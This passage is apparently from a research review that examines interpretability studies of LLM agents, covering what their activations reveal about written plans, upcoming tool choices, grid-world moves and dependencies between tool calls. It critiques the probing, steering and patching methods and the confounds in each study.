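Replaying a run without its written plan shows how much the plan affects the model's later activations. Mehta and Datta (2026) did this in *Plans Fade Fast* with Llama-3.1-70B, running it as a ReAct agent on 80 household tasks in ALFWorld. Before the agent's second action, they asked it to list every physical action it would take. This request and the agent's reply (the plan exchange) stayed in the context for the rest of the task.

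Mehta and Datta then gave the model the same thoughts, actions and observations without the plan exchange. In both versions, they recorded the activation $h$ at the last token before each new action and calculated how far apart the two were:

$$\text{contrast} = 1 - \cos(h_{\text{with plan}},\, h_{\text{without plan}})$$

A contrast of 0 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, and 1 means that they are at right angles. The contrast was below $10^{-8}$ before the plan, when the histories were identical. It averaged 0.453 across 15 sampled layers at the first action after the plan, then fell to 0.110 at the next action, about a quarter as large. The drop was similar for all six types of task and for plans of different lengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, tested on 20 tasks, the contrast fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

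The stored plan stays intact, despite the paper's title. Because of the mask, the activations at the plan's tokens are the same at the second action as at the first, and the model can still attend to them. The effect of the plan exchange at the newest position shrinks, but Mehta and Datta also say that this drop doesn't mean the model erased the plan.

The plan's content may not explain the drop either. The version with the plan is longer, so its later tokens are further from the start of the context. Just before the first measured action, only that version has a request for a plan and a reply, but by the next action both versions end with the same action and observation. An unrelated exchange, such as one about the weather, might therefore also make a large difference at first and a small one later. Mehta and Datta list filler text of the same length and shuffled plans among the controls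 still needed.

The agent's later thoughts may also repeat parts of the plan, such as that it should now heat the egg. The replay includes these thoughts in both versions, so the version without the exchange still contains some of the plan. This could reduce the contrast even if the model relied on the plan just as much. The confounds can add up or cancel out, so the contrast isn't an upper limit on the effect of the plan's content.

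Models that write long reasoning are more likely to restate their plans. For one such model, a Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, Mehta and Datta tried deleting the reasoning from only the replay without the plan. This created a contrast of about 0.02 at layer 32 before there was any plan, so a fair test has to make the same deletions in both replays. They also excluded an earlier set of HotpotQA runs because a software bug had put the plan's text into the version meant to lack it.

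In Qwen3-32B, the contrast grew during the run, reaching about 0.13 by the latest calls. That is close to the level Llama-3.1-70B's contrast had fallen to, though values from different models aren't strictly comparable. This was an exploratory test on 15 tasks, with longer runs than Llama's, so the difference between the models isn't a controlled result, but it shows that the rapid drop isn't general.

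### Predicting and changing the contrast

Mehta and Datta trained a linear model to predict the size of the contrast from the activation at layer 32. On tasks it wasn't trained on, the model explained 84.7% of the variance, compared with 57.5% for a baseline that used only the number of actions since the plan. So the activation contains information about the contrast that the action count doesn't. They chose the layer using all 80 tasks, which may have inflated the result somewhat. The model also predicts only how much the plan exchange matters at that moment, not what the plan says.

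Across 31 runs in which another language model judged that the agent had departed from its plan, the contrast first fell below 0.05 an average of 4.45 steps before the first judged departure. This is weak evidence of a connection, because a contrast that usually falls early will fall before most other events in a run, whether or not they are related.

Changing the activations had no reliable effect on success. Mehta and Datta steered the model at layer 32 along the direction that separated the two versions. At the lowest strength, success rose from 54.7% to 56.0%, but the confidence interval for the change ran from −8.0 to +11.3 points. The first three sets of runs showed a gain of 8.9 points, and two more sets showed a loss of 10.0. Stronger steering lowered success by 3.3 points. Repeatedly putting the plan's text back into the context didn't help either, and the number of tasks solved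 differed by at most one across all versions of that experiment.

None of this shows whether the plan changed the agent's choice of action. In the replay, the model produced actions without the plan, but Mehta and Datta discarded them. Comparing them with the original actions would have been a direct behavioural test, provided the comparison allowed for random variation in sampling.

### Why dropping old messages doesn't isolate the plan

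In a separate experiment, Mehta and Datta removed old messages from the context while Llama-3.1-70B worked on 30 ALFWorld tasks. They ran each task five times under each of four policies. The three policies that removed messages kept the system prompt and the four most recent messages. One of these three also kept the plan exchange, and another added a reminder whenever a probe indicated that one was needed.

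| What stays in the context | Successful runs out of 150 | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full history | 85 | 56.7% |
| Recent messages only | 33 | 22.0% |
| Recent messages and the plan | 31 | 20.7% |
| Recent messages and reminders | 37 | 24.7% |

Losing the plan can't explain the fall from 56.7% to 22.0%, because keeping the plan didn't reverse any of it. The agent also lost its old actions and observations. In a household task, these show which drawers it has opened and what it found there, so an agent without this history might search the same places again. The policies left different amounts of text in the context, too. Mehta and Datta no longer had the results for individual tasks, so they couldn't calculate confidence intervals. The small differences between the three shortened versions may be chance.

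The plan may still be useful when the rest of the history is there. A plan to put the heated egg on the table is little help to an agent that no longer knows whether it has heated the egg. To measure what the plan contributes, an experiment would have to remove only the plan exchange and keep everything else. If success stayed near 56.7%, the agent could do these tasks without the written plan, either because it didn't need one or because it could work one out again from the history.

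## What agents' activations show about coming tool calls

Most research on the activations of tool-using models concerns a single decision, such as whether to call a tool or which one to call. A few studies examine sequences of moves or the links between calls.

### Whether the model needs a tool

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built tasks ranging from easy ones, such as naming the capital of France, to ones no model could do alone, such as answering questions about invented events. They had each of six models answer without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. They then trained a probe to predict this label from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On 2,250 new tasks, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96.

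Obvious differences between the tasks, such as multiplying two very large numbers versus adding 12 and 7, could explain part of that score. The AUROC was still between 0.83 and 0.96 within each level of difficulty, but each level mixes 15 kinds of task, and some kinds are probably harder than others.

The label describes what the model can do, which often differs from what it does next. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls on the 750 easy tasks, which most models can solve reliably without tools. The activations therefore contained information that mostly did not affect whether the model called a tool.

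Sun and colleagues built software that reads the probe's output and begins the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. But the inserted sentence is ordinary text in the model's context, so the result doesn't show that the activations the probe reads affect the tool call.

### Choosing before the reasoning text

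Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict the model's actual choice. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks where the available tools suit only some requests. Just before the first token of reasoning text, the probes predicted whether the model would call a tool with an AUROC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC was lower when the model was about 5% of the way through its reasoning, but returned to nearly 1 by the end. The early prediction agreed with the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

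They also steered the models along the average difference between the early activations in runs with and without a tool call. At the strongest settings, this reversed the decision about whether to call a tool in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. The model replied that it couldn't play songs, but when steered, it wrote in its reasoning that the tool only changes the volume and then argued for setting the volume to 100.

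Esakkiraja and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can settle on an action before it reasons. But they applied the steering both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so the steering could have changed the decision at the end of the reasoning rather than the beginning. Steering only the activations before the reasoning text would test for early commitment.

The high early AUROC also has a simpler explanation. In one of the benchmarks, some prompts list no tools, and others list tools that plainly don't fit the request. A model's activations could encode this as it reads the prompt, and a probe would then predict the decision from them.

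Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found that replacing a verb such as "write" in a request with one such as "discuss" reliably switched the model's decision about whether to call a tool. In their account, the instructions and tool descriptions around the request create a default tendency to call a tool, and verbs like "discuss" activate features that suppress it. A decision that can be read early from a model's activations may therefore be a direct response to the request, computed without representing anything beyond the next call.

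The model's output also provides evidence of how early it can choose a particular tool. *SPORK* (2026) describes a method for speeding up agents by starting likely tool calls before the model has finished reasoning. The software lets Qwen3-32B write one token, inserts the opening of a tool call, and has the model complete it. The tool's name matched the one the model chose after its normal reasoning in 74.6% of cases on τ²-bench and 99.6% on HotpotQA, and the rates on three other benchmarks fell between these.

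The arguments matched much less often. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, they were exactly right in only 7.6% of cases at the start of the reasoning. The rate rose to 61.0% after 80% of the reasoning and to 97.5% at the end. So the model can usually name the right tool for its next call immediately, but it works out the arguments as it reasons. This doesn't show that it had already chosen the tool when the software interrupted, since it could choose one on the spot. An agent that uses one tool most of the time will also score well on tool names.

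### Which tool the model will call

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, used a method that needs only two or three example requests for each tool. They averaged the activations at the last token of each prompt to get a vector for the tool. To predict which tool a new request needs, they found the tool vector closest in direction to the new activation. They also steered the model from one tool to another before it wrote anything, using the scaled difference between the two tools' vectors, much as Maar and colleagues did with rhymes.

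They tested eight models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, on 15 made-up tools, which form 210 ordered pairs. Steering at the last layer made the models call the intended tool in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 1% without steering. Steering with random vectors of the same length switched the tool call in at most three pairs.

Many of the misses occur because a change at the last layer affects only the next token, and four of the tools have names that begin with "get". If steering pushes a request about the weather towards "get_news", the model writes "get", as it would have done anyway, and then completes the name as "get_weather". For this reason, steering at the last layer can't switch the tool in 45 of the 210 pairs. In the three strongest models, it switched the tool in 161 to 163 of the other 165.

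An older abstract of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, on the ICML conference website, gives rates of 77% to 100%. The revised paper counts a switch only if the model writes the tool's full name. When it counts only the first token, the eight models score 81% to 100%, so the scoring method probably explains most of the difference between the two versions.

The revision also changes the explanation. The old abstract attributed nearly all the effect to a higher score for the first token of the tool's name, which would mean that steering only makes the model output a certain word. The newer experiments confirm this for the last layer. But in the middle layers of three models, steering still made 92% to 100% of its switches after Wu and colleagues removed the part of the vector that raises the scores of tool names. At those layers, the vector seems to influence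 which tool the model chooses before the model selects a word to output.

Steering worked less well on real tools. In the simulated airline from τ-bench, which also includes Sun and Kazakov's shop, it switched the chosen tool in 47% to 77% of pairs. On ToolBench, a collection of real programming interfaces, it did so in 23% to 37%. It never switched the choice between "send_email" and "send_message", whose vectors are almost parallel.

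The tool vectors might reflect only the topic of the request, since a text classifier given only the request identified the right tool about as well as the activations did. The airline tasks are a better test because all their tools share a topic. In multi-turn runs of these tasks, a probe predicted the next tool in 61% to 89% of cases across five models. Always guessing the most common tool would have been right in at most 57%. The probe still worked when the researchers replaced the tools' names with arbitrary labels.

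Wu and colleagues took these activations immediately before the model wrote the tool's name, after it had read every earlier observation. The probe therefore gives evidence only about the current call. They also didn't steer agents partway through a multi-turn task, so it is unknown whether switching one tool choice would change the later ones.

### Coming moves in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what an agent's activations show about its next several actions. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to reach a goal in square grids with walls, making one move at a time. The prompt showed the whole grid and the effect of each move was predictable, so the agent could in principle have planned its entire route at the start.

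The researchers first tested whether the activations contained a map of the grid. Using activations from just before the model began to reason, a small neural network correctly identified what was in each cell about 70% of the time, while a linear probe did much worse. The network placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls. Its overall accuracy fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it.

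They then trained a separate probe to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. Let $a_t$ be the move the agent made at step $t$ and $\hat{a}_t$ the predicted one. The score for $N$ moves counts a prediction only if all of the first $N$ are right:

$$\text{prefix accuracy}(N) = P(\hat{a}_1 = a_1, \ldots, \hat{a}_N = a_N)$$

The table gives the reported scores for the best probe:

| Moves that must all be right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Guessing each move at random |
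|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | Lower than before | 0.10% |
| 6 | 5.0% | Lower than before | 0.02% |
| 7 | 3.8% | Lower than before | 0.006% |

Activations after reasoning gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves, while those before reasoning gave better predictions for sequences of five or more. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the broad route to the next move.

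Random guessing is a very weak baseline for the longer sequences, because routes often continue in a straight line. If an agent keeps its direction two times out of three, picking a random direction and repeating it would get the first five moves right in $0.25 \times (2/3)^4 \approx 4.9\%$ of cases, about fifty times the random baseline and not far below the probe's 7.3%. The two-thirds figure is an assumption, but the example shows that a score far above random guessing need not reflect much knowledge of the route.

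The probe might also be computing the moves from the map. If the activations encode a goal below and to the right of the agent, a probe can predict moves down and to the right even if the model hasn't chosen a route. Arghal and colleagues tried probes of three sizes and found that the largest wasn't consistently the best, which is some evidence that the probe wasn't solving the maze itself. But inferring a rough direction takes little computation. This explanation also fits the finding that both the map and the longer move sequences were easier to decode before reasoning than after it.

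Grids with two equally short routes would help distinguish a plan from a map in the agent's activations, since the map alone wouldn't show which route the agent will take. Arghal and colleagues used such grids in a behavioural test. One route contained a useless key, which the agent picked up in 67.3% of runs. A probe that predicted the route more accurately than always guessing the one with the key would be much stronger evidence of a plan.

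The low scores on long sequences don't show that the model lacked a plan, either. After reasoning, the model's next move is almost certain, yet the probe predicted it only two times out of three. The probe could easily have missed a plan for later moves too.

Arghal and colleagues also compared the agent's moves with the maps they had decoded. On average, 82.5% of its moves were the best available on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the real grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The researchers suggest that many of the agent's errors come from a faulty map rather than from failing to pursue the goal. It is hard to say how much of this is coincidence, because two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal on an open grid, so many mistakes could be right on an inaccurate map by chance.

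Preliminary patching experiments swapped in activations from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place. This changed the agent's moves only when all layers were patched at once, and only at the grid tokens or the token just before the move. Patching the grid tokens is close to editing the grid in the prompt, and patching the token just before the move may simply replace a decision the model has already made. Patching one layer at the tokens where the probes had worked had no effect. Information about several coming moves is readable at those tokens, but there is no evidence that the agent uses it from there.

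### Links between tool calls

Sun and Kazakov trained their probe for links on pairs of tool calls from 120 tasks in the simulated shop. They kept the 105 runs with at least two tool calls. The agent completed only 15 of the 120 tasks, so most of these runs failed.

For each pair of calls, the probe received the activations from just after each call ended, each averaged over seven layers and placed side by side. It was tested on each run after training on the other 104. It reached an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.792 for a classifier given only the positions of the calls.

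Stronger baselines narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A classifier that also saw the tool names scored 0.823, and one that measured the overlap between the first call's output and the second call's arguments scored 0.830. When Sun and Kazakov took activations from a copy of the model with random weights, adding them to the positions gave a lower score than using the positions alone. The trained model's activations therefore contain some information about the links that was learned in training and that these baselines don't capture. A probe on just layer 14 of the model's 64 layers did almost as well as the probe that used seven layers.

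They then looked at indirect dependencies. A third call depends indirectly on the first if the first's output supplies an argument of the second and the second's output supplies an argument of the third, but nothing from the first appears in the third. On pairs like this, the probe scored 0.986, compared with 0.823 for position alone. The average gain over position was 0.155 over three sets of runs, and 0.134 with Llama-3.3-70B. The probe did best on the longest chains, scoring 0.995 when the two calls were three or more links apart.

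The higher score on distant calls doesn't show that the model represents distant links more strongly than direct ones, as it might if it had planned the whole task. The two scores come from different tests. In the indirect test, directly linked pairs count as negative cases, and Sun and Kazakov acknowledge that these negatives may be easier to tell apart.

They also tested whether the probe responds to particular values or to the pattern of links. Changing one identifier in a tool's output hardly affected the graph of links that the probe recovered (an effect size of 0.06 standard deviations), while replacing one tool's output with an empty result had an effect of 0.87 standard deviations. They conclude that the probe tracks the pattern of links.

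But only 32 of the 120 changed identifiers were supposed to be used in a later call. An empty result is also a much larger change than a few altered characters, and it can lead the agent to make different calls. Replaying fixed sequences of calls from another benchmark, ComplexFuncBench, avoided the problem of different calls and gave a similar contrast of 0.02 to 0.70. The two changes still differed in size, so the conclusion is plausible but not well established.

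### Recording a link or foreseeing it

The main difficulty with treating these links as a plan is that the probe reads them at the end of the later call, when the earlier output and the later argument are both already in the text. In the question about Google and Instagram's parent company, the lookup returns "Meta" and the model then writes "Meta" in the comparison call. The rule that Sun and Kazakov used to label the pairs can find this link by matching characters.

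A probe could therefore score 0.869, or even a perfect 1, without the model having planned anything in advance. The activations may record that "Meta" came from the earlier call. Such a record could help the model keep track of its data, but it is not a plan, which has to be present before the later call.

The results on ComplexFuncBench fit this explanation. Sun and Kazakov fed the model the benchmark's own calls and results instead of letting it choose the calls, and the probe still scored 0.849 on direct links and 0.943 on indirect ones. The probe can evidently detect links even between calls that the model didn't choose, though the model might have predicted some of those calls before reading them.

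Sun and Kazakov's experiment on ToolHop, a benchmark of questions that need a chain of tools, comes closer to a test of foresight. They took the activation at the first step of generation, apparently before the model writes the call. The earlier output is already in the context by then, so the probe may detect that the model is about to use it. That would be a prediction about the next call, like Wu and colleagues' prediction about the airline tools.

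Testing for a longer plan requires a probe that uses only activations from the earlier call. The paper's appendix reports a probe on single calls that comes close. It distinguished 198 calls whose outputs a later call used from 283 others, with an AUROC of 0.884. If the activations came from just after each call, as in the main experiment, they preceded both the call's output and its later use. But later use is easy to predict for some tools, since an agent that looks up a customer's identifier will nearly always need it for the next request. The paper doesn't compare this probe with predictions from tool names or positions, so the result justifies a proper test but isn't evidence of a plan.

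### Changing the activations at an earlier call

For the patching experiment, Sun and Kazakov found 80 pairs of runs that began with the same tools but differed in one link. In one run of each pair, they replaced the activation at the earlier call with the activation from the other run, then applied the probe at a later, unpatched call.

In Qwen3-32B, a patch at layer 57 moved the probe's output towards the other run in 87.5% of pairs, with an average shift of 0.0082. A patch at layer 41 moved it away from the other run by 0.0113, and one at layer 14 had no clear effect. Llama-3.3-70B showed larger shifts in the expected direction at two layers and a shift in the wrong direction at a third. Some information seems to carry over from one call to the next, but the effect in Qwen3-32B is tiny and depends on the layer.

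Patching never changed the next tool call in either the agent or Llama-3.3-70B. A patch can also reduce a model's confidence in its choice without changing the choice, but there was no sign of this, since the probability of the other run's call hardly moved in either model.

The information may have a function anyway, because the agent could still read the earlier call from unpatched positions. Sun and Kazakov describe their findings as evidence about representation, not control of behaviour.

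### The result on single-shot plans

Sun and Kazakov repeated the analysis on other benchmarks, including 200 single-shot plans from TaskBench. The table gives AUROCs for indirect dependencies:

| Benchmark | How the calls arose | Activations | Position alone | Reported gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| τ-bench shop | The agent chose each call after reading results | 0.977 | 0.82 | +0.155 |
| ToolHop | The agent chose each call after reading results | 0.966 | 0.805 | +0.161 |
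| ComplexFuncBench | The researchers replayed the benchmark's calls and results | 0.943 | 0.872 | +0.060 |
| TaskBench | Single-shot plans, with no results | 0.888 | 0.891 | −0.02 |

Some of the reported gains don't equal the difference between the two scores. Subtracting the scores gives a gain of −0.003 for TaskBench and 0.071 for ComplexFuncBench. The pattern is the same with the reported gains or the calculated ones.

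The probe scored 0.888 on TaskBench, so it could read the links between tool calls in single-shot plans too. It did no better there than the order of the calls, because a planner usually lists a tool after the tools whose outputs it needs, and often straight after them. The abstract's statement that the part of the signal that position can't explain vanishes in single-shot planning therefore doesn't show that only interleaved agents represent the structure of a task internally.

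The order of the calls also explains the results better than the design does. ComplexFuncBench has observations between its calls, as in interleaved execution, but its call order is almost as informative as TaskBench's, and its gain is well below the other two. Sun and Kazakov expected the gain to shrink as order becomes more informative. The trend is weak evidence because it rests on only four benchmarks, but it gives no reason to attribute the difference to single-shot planning itself.

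TaskBench also differs from the shop in its tasks and tools, and it supplies the dependency graph, whereas the shop's graph comes from matching text. Any of these differences could affect the gain.

Even a fair comparison of this kind would not show whether a single-shot planner has an internal plan. A model might already represent every later call while writing its first, but the probe would still add nothing if the order of calls in the finished plan showed all the dependencies.

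### Comparisons that are still missing

A brief literature search in October 2026 found no study that uses activations to predict which tools an agent will call several steps later. The grid-world study is the closest. However, future moves on a fully visible grid are easier to infer than future tool calls, which may depend on results that are not yet available.

None of the studies described here recorded activations from both designs on the same tasks. Otani and colleagues ran both designs on the same questions, but they measured accuracy, token use and repeated calls rather than activations. Of their four models, outsiders can record activations only from Qwen3-235B, the only one with downloadable weights.

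A researcher with an open model could run the test suggested earlier on both designs, using a probe to predict the third tool from the activations at the end of the first call. Up to that point, the two designs can use the same question and tools and differ only in their instructions. The baseline would be a classifier that sees the instructions, the question and the first call. If the probe predicted the third tool better than this baseline for single-shot planning but not for interleaved execution, that would be the first good evidence that the design affects how far ahead the model plans.

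Patching at the same point would test whether the later calls depend on what the probe read, but the results would be harder to compare. Only the second call separates the patched tokens from the third call in single-shot planning, while interleaved execution adds two observations and perhaps a lot of reasoning text. A patch might therefore have less effect in interleaved execution simply because it is further from the third call. Inserting irrelevant text of the same length into the single-shot plan would help show whether distance alone explains the difference.
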